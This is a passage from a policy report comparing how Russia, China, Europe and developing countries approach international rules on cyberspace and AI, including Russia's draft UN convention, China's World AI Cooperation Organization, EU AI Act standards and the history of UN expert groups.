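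Russia published a full draft of the treaty in 2011, and Interkomitet's *Concept of a Convention on International Information Security* reproduces its articles. Article 1 gives the treaty's subject as government activity to ensure international information security. Russia then published a concept paper in 2021 and the updated outline in 2023. Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria co-sponsored the 2023 version, according to the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press-release on the Concept of the UN Convention on International Information Security* (2023).

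The 2023 text lists principles from which negotiators could draft articles. Many of these principles repeat commitments that states have already made voluntarily.

| Subject | What Russia proposes | Closest existing commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | States refrain from threatening or using force against another state's information infrastructure | The UN Charter's general ban on force |
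| Critical infrastructure | States do not knowingly carry out or support activity that damages it | Norm (f), voluntary |
| Territory and proxies | States do not use their territory or intermediaries for wrongful acts, and try to stop others from doing so | Norm (c), voluntary |
| Information | Each state manages its own "information and cultural space" | None among the eleven norms |
| Accusations | States substantiate any accusation; an attack's origin in a country does not by itself make that state responsible | UN expert reports of 2015 and 2021, as guidance |
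| Technology markets | States do not use technological dominance to monopolise markets or deny others access | None among the eleven norms |
| Compliance | A verification mechanism operates under the UN | Voluntary reporting |

Russia mainly argues that voluntary norms bind no one, whereas a treaty would give the victim of an attack a legal claim. For critical infrastructure, a treaty could also close the gap in norm (f), which covers only attacks that are already unlawful. The unofficial English translation of Russia's outline lists damage to critical infrastructure as a separate ground from the violation of international law. If negotiators kept that wording, a government could not avoid the rule by claiming that its attack on a power grid was lawful.

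Russia also argues that changing threats and the unique features of ICT call for further rules, possibly binding ones, according to Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN's new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026). The US answers that the UN Charter and other international law already apply. They do, but states disagree about how they apply to particular operations, and a treaty is one way to settle such disagreements.

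The Foreign Ministry saw growing support for a binding instrument. Four co-sponsors are weak evidence of that, although many governments that like the idea of a treaty may not want to co-sponsor this one.

#### Accusations and evidence

Holding a state responsible for a cyberattack requires attribution, which means showing that the state was behind it. This is hard because attackers send their traffic through computers in other countries and sometimes copy each other's tools. Governments that name a culprit often rely on secret intelligence, which they won't publish because it would reveal how they got it. The accused state may then face sanctions within weeks without being able to examine the evidence. For this reason Russia regards attribution as a political weapon, and its outline rules out unsubstantiated accusations, especially those that states use to justify sanctions.

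States agree on the principle more than their rhetoric suggests. In 2015 a UN expert group that included Americans and Russians agreed that states should substantiate such accusations, and that an attack's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to blame that state.

Russia also has an interest in making accusations harder. In May 2022, the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed it for disabling Viasat satellite modems about an hour before it invaded Ukraine. Russia routinely denies such charges. Its outline sets no standard of proof, so an accused government could call any evidence insufficient. This weakens the case for a binding treaty, because victims can enforce a ban on cyberattacks only if someone can establish who carried them out.

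A credible verification body could solve the problem. Russia proposes verification under the UN, but it leaves the details to negotiation and suggests permanent bodies in which all treaty parties take part. If such a body worked by consensus, the accused state could block a finding against itself. A panel of independent investigators would be more convincing, but Russia distrusts many of the people who do this work. At the Global Mechanism in July 2026, it justified its objections to outside organisations partly by accusing them of "unfounded political attribution", according to the UN transcript.

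#### Technological dominance

The economic clauses receive less attention but may be among the hardest for the United States to accept. Russia would forbid states, and companies acting with their help, to use technological dominance to monopolise ICT markets, restrict access to advanced technology or make other countries more dependent. It would also rule out "undue restrictions", including unilateral sanctions that block access to peaceful technology, and asks for a "just distribution" of income from the ICT trade. Russia's 2021 policy already contained a similar passage about technological dominance, which Olejnik quotes in *Updated Russian technology policy relating to cybersecurity*.

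The outline does not mention AI, but these clauses would affect it through chips and software. US export controls on advanced AI chips are meant to restrict access to cutting-edge technology. A government that signed Russia's text could be accused of breaking the treaty whenever it tightened such controls, even if it had never attacked anyone's network.

### China's case: access to AI through the UN

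China puts much less emphasis on a treaty. Its main statement on AI, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), calls for governments to cooperate and contains no enforcement mechanism. Premier Li Qiang announced it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, a few days after the White House published its own action plan. The Chinese plan sets out practical steps for an initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023.

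Most of the thirteen points concern development. China wants countries to build data centres and clean power, share data, support open-source software and use AI in farming, medicine and schools. It asks leading AI countries to help others through joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. Chinese officials present developing countries' under-representation as a problem of governance as well as of wealth. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) ("Global AI governance depends on action"), an article in the state-run Economic Daily, argues that these countries have far too little representation in AI governance and that existing arrangements are badly fragmented.

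China proposes making the UN the "main channel", which would address the problem of representation. Developing countries are a majority there, while the G7 has seven members and the OECD consists mostly of rich countries. China also supported the creation of the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance. This position suits China, which has good relations with many of the governments that would vote, but that does not make the argument about representation wrong.

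In the plan, China calls AI an "international public good". Economists use "public good" for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. The term fits an open-weight model fairly well, because the developer cannot easily take back copies that people have downloaded, but it poorly suits the chips and electricity needed to run it. Xi made a similar appeal at the 2026 conference, saying that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

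China applies similar reasoning to technical standards. A published standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and common standards let a hospital in Laos, for example, combine equipment from different suppliers. The plan supports the work of the ITU, ISO and IEC, asks industry to help write standards faster, and proposes common standards for computing power and for the energy and water that AI uses. A standard that is open to everyone can still favour the company or country that wrote the first draft.

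In the tenth point, on safety, China proposes timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, different rules for different levels of risk, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. It wants governments to share information about threats and develop emergency responses. Elsewhere in the plan, it suggests platforms through which countries could recognise each other's safety assessments. Western specialists have made similar proposals, so there seems to be common ground. But China does not say which models would face the strictest rules, who would test them, or what would happen to a developer that failed.

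In July 2026, China's economic planning agency and other departments issued a newer, more practical plan. Its measures cover eight areas, including better data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on the day it published the 2025 plan. According to ANSI, the organisation was meant to coordinate global efforts, complement the UN, share China's advances in AI and help prevent a few countries or companies from monopolising the technology. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter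 Western Dominance*).

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its global governance. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of President Vladimir Putin's office, signed for Russia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

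The founders also included Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Asian members included Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members.

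The United States, Britain and the members of the European Union are not among the signatories that these accounts name. Without them, the group lacks most of the leading AI developers outside China. Many other governments seem to have hesitated too. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the conference that opened the next day, well over three times the number of countries that had signed. Still, the members include Brazil and Indonesia, large democracies with good relations with Western countries, so membership extends beyond China's and Russia's closest partners.

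The organisation's powers appear to be modest. A Xinhua report by Sun and Zhou (2026), *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, lists three areas of work: helping countries build AI capacity, matching suppliers with users while encouraging industrial cooperation, and supporting the UN's role in governance. It describes the organisation as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says membership will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development. None of the three tasks would authorise the organisation to inspect a laboratory or stop a model's release.

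This assurance makes it easier for governments to join, but it limits what the organisation can do about severe risks. It also puts China closer to the United States than the two countries' speeches suggest, because Washington rejects international control over its developers and the organisation Beijing founded promises not to interfere with its members.

Technical standards may be the more important part of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a group of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among the organisation's main functions, along with making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Members could use the organisation to prepare common positions for ISO, IEC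 and the ITU. They could also adopt common specifications among themselves, which would let China spread its standards without winning a vote in those bodies. The agreement allows members to keep cooperating with other partners, so joining would not force them to choose.

The organisation is in some tension with China's other arguments. China wants the UN to be the main channel and complains of fragmentation, yet it has founded a separate body that is not a UN agency. Its best defence is that the UN was moving slowly and that the new body can deliver training and equipment while the UN handles wider governance. China was the first to ratify the agreement, in November 2026, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), but the organisation has yet to start operating.

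### Where their interests part

Binding Hook's article treats Russia and China as the leaders of one camp in UN cyber negotiations, with a "state-centric, authoritarian vision". That is reasonable on procedure and sovereignty, but China did not co-sponsor Russia's outline for a convention in May 2023, even though the outline cites Chinese contributions several times. When delegations suggested topics for the Global Mechanism in March 2026, China asked for data and supply chain security, while Russia and Iran pressed for language on new binding obligations. Supply chains matter a great deal to China because several Western governments have banned its network equipment.

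China has far more to gain from the spread of AI because it has major developers and sells digital infrastructure abroad. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was the largest open model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Zweifel-Keegan argues that openness also helps China economically. China lacks the computing power to serve the world from its own data centres, but the countries that run open models pay for the computing themselves. Foreign users then test the models and build tools around them, which improves the products and increases reliance on Chinese standards.

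No Russian company is among the world's leading AI developers, so Russia mainly worries about depending on foreign suppliers. As a buyer under sanctions, it has naturally proposed a ban on exploiting technological dominance. China has supported similar language but may become less supportive as its market share grows, because a country that ran its ministries on Chinese models and data centres could invoke the same clause against Beijing.

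China and Russia also differ in their approach to standards bodies. China has national committees that mirror SC 42 and the ISO/IEC subcommittee on information security, and ANSI reports that one Chinese institute runs the secretariats of both national committees. Chinese experts can therefore pursue their aims through the existing system, where China is already a major participant. Russia's outline does not mention ISO, IEC or the ITU. It proposes gradually reforming the internet's protocols to keep criminals off the network, and relies on a treaty.

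China also has more reason than Russia to take part in talks on AI safety, and more to offer. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a British summit in November 2023, which Russia did not attend. Any limit on the most capable models would need Chinese agreement because Chinese companies build some of them. Russia could sign such a limit without giving up much, but its signature would have little effect on the laboratories doing the most advanced work. Russia matters more to rules on how governments use AI in cyberattacks, because its own conduct is part of the problem. Progress with one of these governments therefore need not depend on agreement with the other.

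### Censorship, experts and Western control

The main criticism of state-led rules is that they would legitimise censorship. CFR's *The Dangers of a New Russian Proposal for a UN Convention* (2023) warns of the consequences if the proposal gains support at the UN, and supports an alternative with what its summary calls a freer vision of internet governance. Russia and China already censor the internet without a treaty, but the text would give them a legal answer to foreign criticism and perhaps a basis for demanding other governments' help. Russia has tried to regulate content by treaty before. TASS reported in 2023 that Russia had insisted on provisions against "extremism" during the UN negotiations on cybercrime.

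Critics also fear that governments will shut out people who understand the technology. Russia alone objected to 43 of the outside organisations that applied to attend the Global Mechanism's first plenary session. New Zealand told the meeting that small, remote countries do not always have ready access to such experts, and that excluding them made the discussion less equal. If so, governments that exclude experts undermine the equality of states they claim to defend. Switzerland added that Russia had helped outside groups enter the UN talks by initiating the Open-Ended Working Group.

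China replied that interested governments could meet these groups separately and use whatever they found helpful. That might be enough for a diplomat who needs a briefing, but it would work less well for AI, where companies and independent researchers hold much of the evidence about what the leading models can do. China seems to recognise this in its approach to AI. Its 2025 plan supports a "multi-stakeholder governance model" and encourages companies and researchers from different countries to share their experience, although it also insists on respect for national sovereignty.

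China and Russia can argue that the system they want to replace was never neutral. Until 2016 the US Commerce Department oversaw the internet's central directory of domain names under a contract. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the United States was collecting data from American internet companies on a vast scale. A Russian negotiator blamed the digital gap between countries on "neocolonial practices", according to TASS. Western governments have restricted content too. In March 2022 the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in the bloc, though RT's French branch was able to challenge the ban in an independent court, where it lost.

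The case is stronger for AI than for the older internet, because access to a leading model can depend on one company and one government. In 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models, then reversed the order. Zweifel-Keegan reports that American technology executives feared the episode would undermine Washington's efforts to sell AI abroad. A foreign ministry that had built a public service on one of those models would have had good reason to look for a supplier that could not cut off its access.

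This history is a good reason to seek alternatives to American technology and to give other countries more influence over the rules. It is a much weaker reason to let each government control what its citizens may read, because reducing Washington's influence over the network does not help people whose own governments block websites.

Chinese technology might not give a country much autonomy either. Zweifel-Keegan argues that countries that adopt Chinese models may also have to follow the hardware requirements that come with them. A ministry could keep running an open model it had already downloaded even if Beijing objected, but it might still need China for the next version and for the machines to run it on.

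## Europe and developing countries: existing rules, inclusion and capacity

When the Global Mechanism, the UN's new forum on ICT security, met to organise itself in March 2026, Egypt, Senegal, Nigeria and Malaysia sided with the European Union in wanting the chair to choose the diplomats who would run the working groups. Russia, China, Iran and Cuba wanted all states to approve the choice by consensus. Egypt and Senegal objected that delay would waste the months before the next session and damage the forum's credibility, especially with developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The European governments probably cared more about denying Russia another veto.

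European and developing countries often take the same side for different reasons. European governments want states to carry out the rules they have already accepted, in a way that covers human rights and includes outside experts. They also want AI standards that support their own regulation. Developing countries mostly want training, money, computing power and a vote on rules that others now write.

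### Existing law, human rights and outside experts

The EU and close partners such as Britain, Canada and Japan agree with the United States that international law already applies in cyberspace, but they seem keener for the UN to work out how it applies. At the March session, the EU wanted to improve a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the eleven norms. Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and Sudan suggested applying the rules to concrete scenarios. For example, delegates could imagine an attack on a hospital's network and ask which norms it breaks and what the country hosting the attackers' servers should do. They could then repeat the exercise with an AI agent instead of human hackers.

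Starting with the existing norms is sensible because Russia and China have already accepted them, and negotiators would have to win both countries over again for any new text. Reopening the rules could also weaken them. But scenarios help only if governments are willing to discuss conduct that resembles their own, and a state that ignores a voluntary norm today can still ignore it once there is a checklist.

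European governments also want texts on AI to name human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares government statements at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates alongside China, did not mention human rights. But the division was not simply between rich and poor countries. Japan also omitted human rights, and Uruguay, whose diplomats delivered the Group's statement, included them in its own.

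The wording matters because a safety rule can give a government new powers, such as a right to see what people ask a chatbot, and a human rights clause gives citizens and courts a basis for challenging those powers. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the coalition, an alliance of 41 countries that the United States has decided to leave, also wants AI governance to be based on human rights law. But every such clause gives governments that dislike it another reason to withhold consensus.

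The third European demand is for companies, engineers and researchers to take part, because they run the networks and build the models under discussion. But states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to the Global Mechanism in its first accreditation round, according to *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) by EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded research project. The objecting states did not have to give reasons. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, takes a similar position on another UN body, the ITU. In its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), it opposes extending the ITU's mandate into areas that multistakeholder organisations now manage.

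Admitting more experts would not by itself make the talks more representative. EU Cyber Direct expects most of the expertise to come from well-funded organisations in Europe and North America unless someone pays for others to take part. A government in West Africa might reasonably want outside experts to join the talks and still worry that too few will come from its own region.

### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

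Europe's interest in technical standards comes largely from how it writes law. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Articles 9 to 15 cover, in general terms, risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must make it appropriately accurate, but the Act does not name a test or a pass mark.

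The EU leaves that detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European associations of national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the text, and national members comment and vote on it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the finished standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard brings the legal presumption of compliance only after this publication. The company selling hiring software then has a procedure to follow, and a regulator who doubts its compliance has to explain why the procedure was not enough.

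The committee is far behind schedule. The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, and set a deadline of April 2025. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline published by the Council of the EU. The main high-risk duties were due to begin that same month, so companies would have had almost no time to prepare even if the committee had met the new deadline. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources, and a committee that was one of the largest and most diverse in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work, so the committee could not just adopt an existing text.

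In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts to skip the formal vote if national members approved them at the earlier consultation stage. Comments from that consultation would then have to wait for the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. It saved time but somewhat weakened consensus, which is supposed to be the reason for using a standards body.

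The first result was EN 18286, published in July 2026. It specifies a quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests, documents and monitors its AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard mainly to Article 17 of the Act. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are to follow.

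By then the EU had postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI that made this change, legislators blamed late standards and late preparations by national authorities for making compliance harder than they had expected. The pace of work in a committee of volunteers and company employees therefore helped determine when a law passed by an elected parliament would apply. The EU is nonetheless relying on standards even more. In the same regulation, legislators told the Commission to request further ones so that companies can meet the AI Act and older product-safety laws together.

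The delay matters less for severe AI risk because these standards cover uses such as hiring and policing, while much of what worries specialists in cyberattacks or loss of control lies in general-purpose models like Anthropic's flaw-finding one. For now, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice for those models. The delay is still a warning, because JTC 21 needed more than three years to finish one standard on management procedures, a fairly familiar subject, and tests for dangerous capabilities would be newer and harder to agree on.

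#### Competition with international standards

European and international standards can compete even though CEN and ISO have had an agreement since 1991 to share work and avoid duplication. ISO and IEC published a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It lets an organisation set its own objectives for AI and decide which risks it can accept. The AI Act addresses risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which a company cannot accept on their behalf, so the European committee JTC 21 wrote a separate standard.

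Suppose a firm in Singapore is certified to the international standard and wants to sell medical software in Germany. The certificate may help it organise the work, but only a harmonised European standard carries a legal presumption of compliance. The firm must either follow that standard as well or prove its compliance another way. If running two systems costs too much, it may apply the European one everywhere, even where regulators don't require it. A government drafting its own AI law can then copy either model, and the one its exporters already use has an advantage.

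### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess risks, and consider whether to ban uses that they find incompatible with those principles.

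The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories: the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and 15 states in Europe and the Caucasus, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. A Council of Europe leaflet (2026) counts all G7 members as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy signed only through the EU. No African country has signed, and neither have China, India or Russia.

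As of 23 October 2026, only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. Since no EU country has signed separately, countries such as the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine would probably have to supply most of them. The United States signed under President Biden, but its ratification seems very unlikely given the Trump administration's stance on AI regulation.

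The convention is binding, but it also gives parties some choice in how they regulate companies. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but for other companies they may take different measures that serve the same purpose. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations directly to these other companies, while Ukraine has chosen to take different measures. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, so postponing the Act's high-risk duties presumably delays part of what the EU has promised under the convention.

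The treaty's largest gaps are in areas where AI may be most dangerous. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty therefore would not cover a military's use of a flaw-finding model to attack a power grid, or most of what a developer does before releasing a model.

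This treaty is somewhat at odds with Europe's position on cyberspace, where European governments tell Russia that states should apply existing law before writing more. Their best answer is that the convention mostly applies existing human rights to a new technology. Russia can say something similar about its own proposal, since many of its clauses repeat norms that states have already accepted. The Europeans' real concern seems to be what Russia wants in a treaty and how it would use one. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't count against binding rules in general.

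### Whether Europe exports its regulation as standards

The strongest complaint about the European approach is that it spreads European law quietly. A foreign parliament would notice a request to adopt the AI Act, but a technical standard attracts much less attention, even though it can contain the same choices about acceptable risk, human oversight and discrimination. Foreign companies adopt the standard because they want European customers, so a committee in which only European national bodies had a vote has in effect made the decision for those companies' governments.

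The problem is worse where standards are less voluntary than in Europe. Hogeveen and colleagues observe that government bodies in several emerging economies, including China, Indonesia and Brazil, have traditionally set compulsory standards for industry. If a ministry there copies a European standard, it may make a voluntary standard compulsory. European law lets companies prove compliance in other ways, which the copy might not allow.

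Europeans can reply that any country may set conditions for products sold in its territory, and that publishing the details saves foreign firms from guessing what regulators want. Foreign companies can also join the drafting through their European subsidiaries. A standard that protects job applicants from discrimination may suit people in Nairobi as well as in Berlin, and Kenya's government remains free to reject it.

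These replies are convincing for products sold in Europe but weaker for countries that feel pressure to follow rules they had no part in writing. Europe asks the UN to be inclusive, yet its own process has drawn complaints even at home. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the European Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting. JTC 21 has since set up a task group on inclusiveness. The EU could do more to meet the objection from countries outside Europe by taking its texts to SC 42, where national bodies from other continents can amend them, and by paying for some of those bodies to attend.

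### What developing countries ask for

Software with a serious flaw is as vulnerable in Dakar as in San Francisco, but Dakar probably has fewer people who can fix it. If AI makes attacks cheaper, countries with small security teams will probably suffer early, and they have almost no influence over the companies that build the models. Two groups of campaigners from developing countries said in a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy organisation, that a handful of American and Chinese companies control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity.

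Governments make a similar complaint about dependence. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries may come to rely on foreign systems trained on their own national data. For example, a health ministry could hand over patient records and later pay to use the model that a foreign company trained on them. The South Centre adds that a few large economies cannot decide AI governance by themselves.

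The Group of 77 (2026) made this case most fully in its statement to the Global Dialogue, calling AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It wants capacity building to go beyond isolated training courses and strengthen universities, research centres and regulators. It also asks for technology transfer, finance, and fair access to data and digital infrastructure. In its view, the next divide will be in the capacity to shape AI as well as to use it. A country that can only buy a finished model cannot easily check how the model performs in a local language or whether it is safe to connect to a power grid.

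Funding is the difficult part of building AI capacity. In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General published a report on ways to give every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", including access to computing power. All the options were voluntary, according to Digital Watch's summary, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* (2025). A year later, the Group of 77 was still asking governments to put such financing into operation. In the cyber talks, the Open-Ended Working Group likewise left a proposed voluntary fund unresolved, and many developing countries pressed the Global Mechanism to set it up. Guterres told the 2026 AI conference in Shanghai that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of AI investment. He also said that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for AI training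 and exchange, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

Developing countries want decisions made in the UN because membership there comes with a vote or at least the right to object. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue. By contrast, only a few dozen national bodies work on standards in SC 42. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 179 member states reached consensus on priorities that included AI at the ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026. They did so even though the United States had proposed barring the agency from work on AI governance.

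A vote is of limited use to a delegation that cannot follow the discussion. In April 2026 the Group of 77 asked for travel support so that its members could attend the Dialogue. EU Cyber Direct points to requests for interpretation at the Global Mechanism, and to the difficulty of covering two working groups with one or two diplomats. Rich countries that say they want an inclusive process could pay for travel and interpretation now, since both cost little compared with data centres.

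#### Differences among developing countries

A joint statement by more than 130 governments leaves out whatever they disagree about. In the March dispute over appointments, Egypt, Senegal, Nigeria and Malaysia backed the chair, while Nicaragua and Cuba supported Russia. Argentina wanted all states to keep control of the working groups' agenda, but Morocco wanted the groups to choose their own priorities. Senegal also proposed that reports record disagreements as well as agreements, so that work would not be lost whenever consensus failed.

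Developing countries also disagree about outside experts. Sudan and Antigua and Barbuda said that experts could improve the discussion, and Vietnam and the Dominican Republic thought they could make the results more practical. Sudan and Vietnam added that the process must remain between governments. Iran wanted the working groups to follow the same restrictive rules as the plenary. These positions do not divide neatly between democracies and authoritarian states. Vietnam, a one-party state, was more welcoming to experts than Iran and has also joined China's AI cooperation organisation.

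China, which sides with the Group of 77, shares its complaint that a few countries dominate AI, and offers training and open models. But the campaigners whose statement CIPESA published count Chinese companies as part of the dominant group. They also want governance grounded in human rights, which the Group's statement left out. A government may represent its people's interest in cheaper computing without saying how it intends to use AI on them.

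### Whether capacity building crowds out severe risk

In its statement to the Dialogue, the Group of 77 listed four areas for future work: capacity building, finance, practical partnerships and better coordination within the UN. None concerns catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The Group did endorse safe AI, human oversight and accountability, but immediately added that concrete support must accompany these principles. It proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance and technology.

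EJIL: Talk! found that governments' statements contained very little about a forum to keep AI from endangering peace or security, and that universal access to the technology was the recurring theme most likely to produce commitments. Training programmes are also an attractive subject for a two-day annual meeting, where time is short, because nobody opposes them in principle. A meeting could therefore succeed on access and training without making anyone safer from a dangerous model. Wider access could even add to the danger if it gave more people capable models without better safeguards.

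At least some of the capacity building that developing countries want is part of managing severe risk. A government cannot enforce a rule on AI testing if it employs nobody who understands the test. Nor can it stop attackers from using servers on its territory, as it should under norm (c), if it cannot detect them. Rich countries also benefit from this capacity building, because attackers can reach them through badly defended networks elsewhere. In Shanghai, Guterres named both safety guardrails and capacity building among his priorities.

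Poorer countries have little reason to support limits on AI if they expect those limits to slow their own access while others keep the most powerful systems. Offers of training or computing power could make the limits easier to accept, but the Group of 77 has not clearly said what it would give in return.

The charge of crowding out also puts too much blame on countries that build few advanced models. The United States rejects international authority over its developers, and China has proposed no penalty for a developer that fails a safety test. Less discussion of training would not change either position. But some kinds of capacity building reduce severe risk more than others. Teams that respond to cyberattacks and laboratories that test models help directly. A shared data centre for universities may be worth building for research and growth, but it will do much less to stop a cross-border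 AI accident.

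## Whether cyberspace needs a new treaty: the record of the UN talks

Kiribati, a country of about 120,000 people, sent three officials to the Global Mechanism's first full session in July 2026. Its delegate asked other governments to hold off on new binding rules for cyberspace until small states had the lawyers to apply the existing ones. Iran's delegate told the same meeting that the question "cannot be deferred indefinitely", according to the UN's automatic transcript.

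Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela want to negotiate a treaty. The European Union and many others want states to carry out the eleven voluntary norms and work out how existing law applies. Both camps accept the norms and the UN Charter. They disagree about whether the law has gaps, and about whether a government that ignores a voluntary norm would respect a binding one. The record of the talks provides much evidence about what governments can agree on and how they behave afterwards, but it cannot settle whether the law has gaps.

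### The expert groups and the failure of 2017

From 2004, the UN held the talks in Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), committees of 15 to 25 government nominees that met behind closed doors. It convened six groups, and four agreed on a report. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, credits those four reports with gradually building common standards for state conduct. Meyer advises ICT4Peace, a Swiss organisation that has followed the talks from the start.

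The first group ended in 2005 without a report. Its experts disagreed about military uses of ICT and about whether the talks should cover the content of information as well as the networks that carry it. The second group, chaired by a Russian diplomat, agreed on a short text in 2010. It recommended more dialogue on norms, confidence-building measures, and help for poorer countries, but left legal questions for later.

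In 2013 the experts agreed that international law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of ICT, which was the point that mattered most to the United States and its allies. They also affirmed that sovereignty covers the ICT infrastructure on a state's territory, which was more important to Russia and China.

The 2015 group added the eleven norms, which include protecting critical infrastructure and not attacking the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. The experts got further on the law by avoiding its usual terms. They listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without saying that these belong to international humanitarian law, the rules that limit conduct in war. They also noted that states may take measures the Charter recognises, but did not use the term "self-defence". In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states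 to be guided by the report.

The next group tried to replace the hints with plain statements, and in June 2017 it failed. The dispute concerned three bodies of law:

- Humanitarian law forbids armed forces to target civilians or to cause them excessive harm. In a war, it would limit a cyberattack on a power grid that also supplies a hospital.
- The right of self-defence allows a state to use force after an armed attack. If a cyberattack can count as an armed attack, the victim may be entitled to answer it with missiles.
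- The law of countermeasures lets the victim of a lesser breach respond with acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as disabling the attacker's servers.

Cuba's expert objected that the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and excuse unilateral punishment by states that claimed to be victims. Russia and China also resisted parts of the legal text. Michele Markoff, the American expert, replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace without limits.

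Cuba's argument is weak when applied to humanitarian law. As Brazil told the Global Mechanism in July 2026, that law applies whether or not a war is lawful, and if recognising it legitimised cyberwarfare, its existence would legitimise war in general. The argument is stronger when applied to self-defence and countermeasures, because those rules do make some hostile acts lawful, and the victim initially decides whom to blame. Cuba itself made this connection in 2026, when it complained that no multilateral body can impartially determine where an attack came from. That is a good reason to want such a body, but it does not seem to justify delaying protection for civilians.

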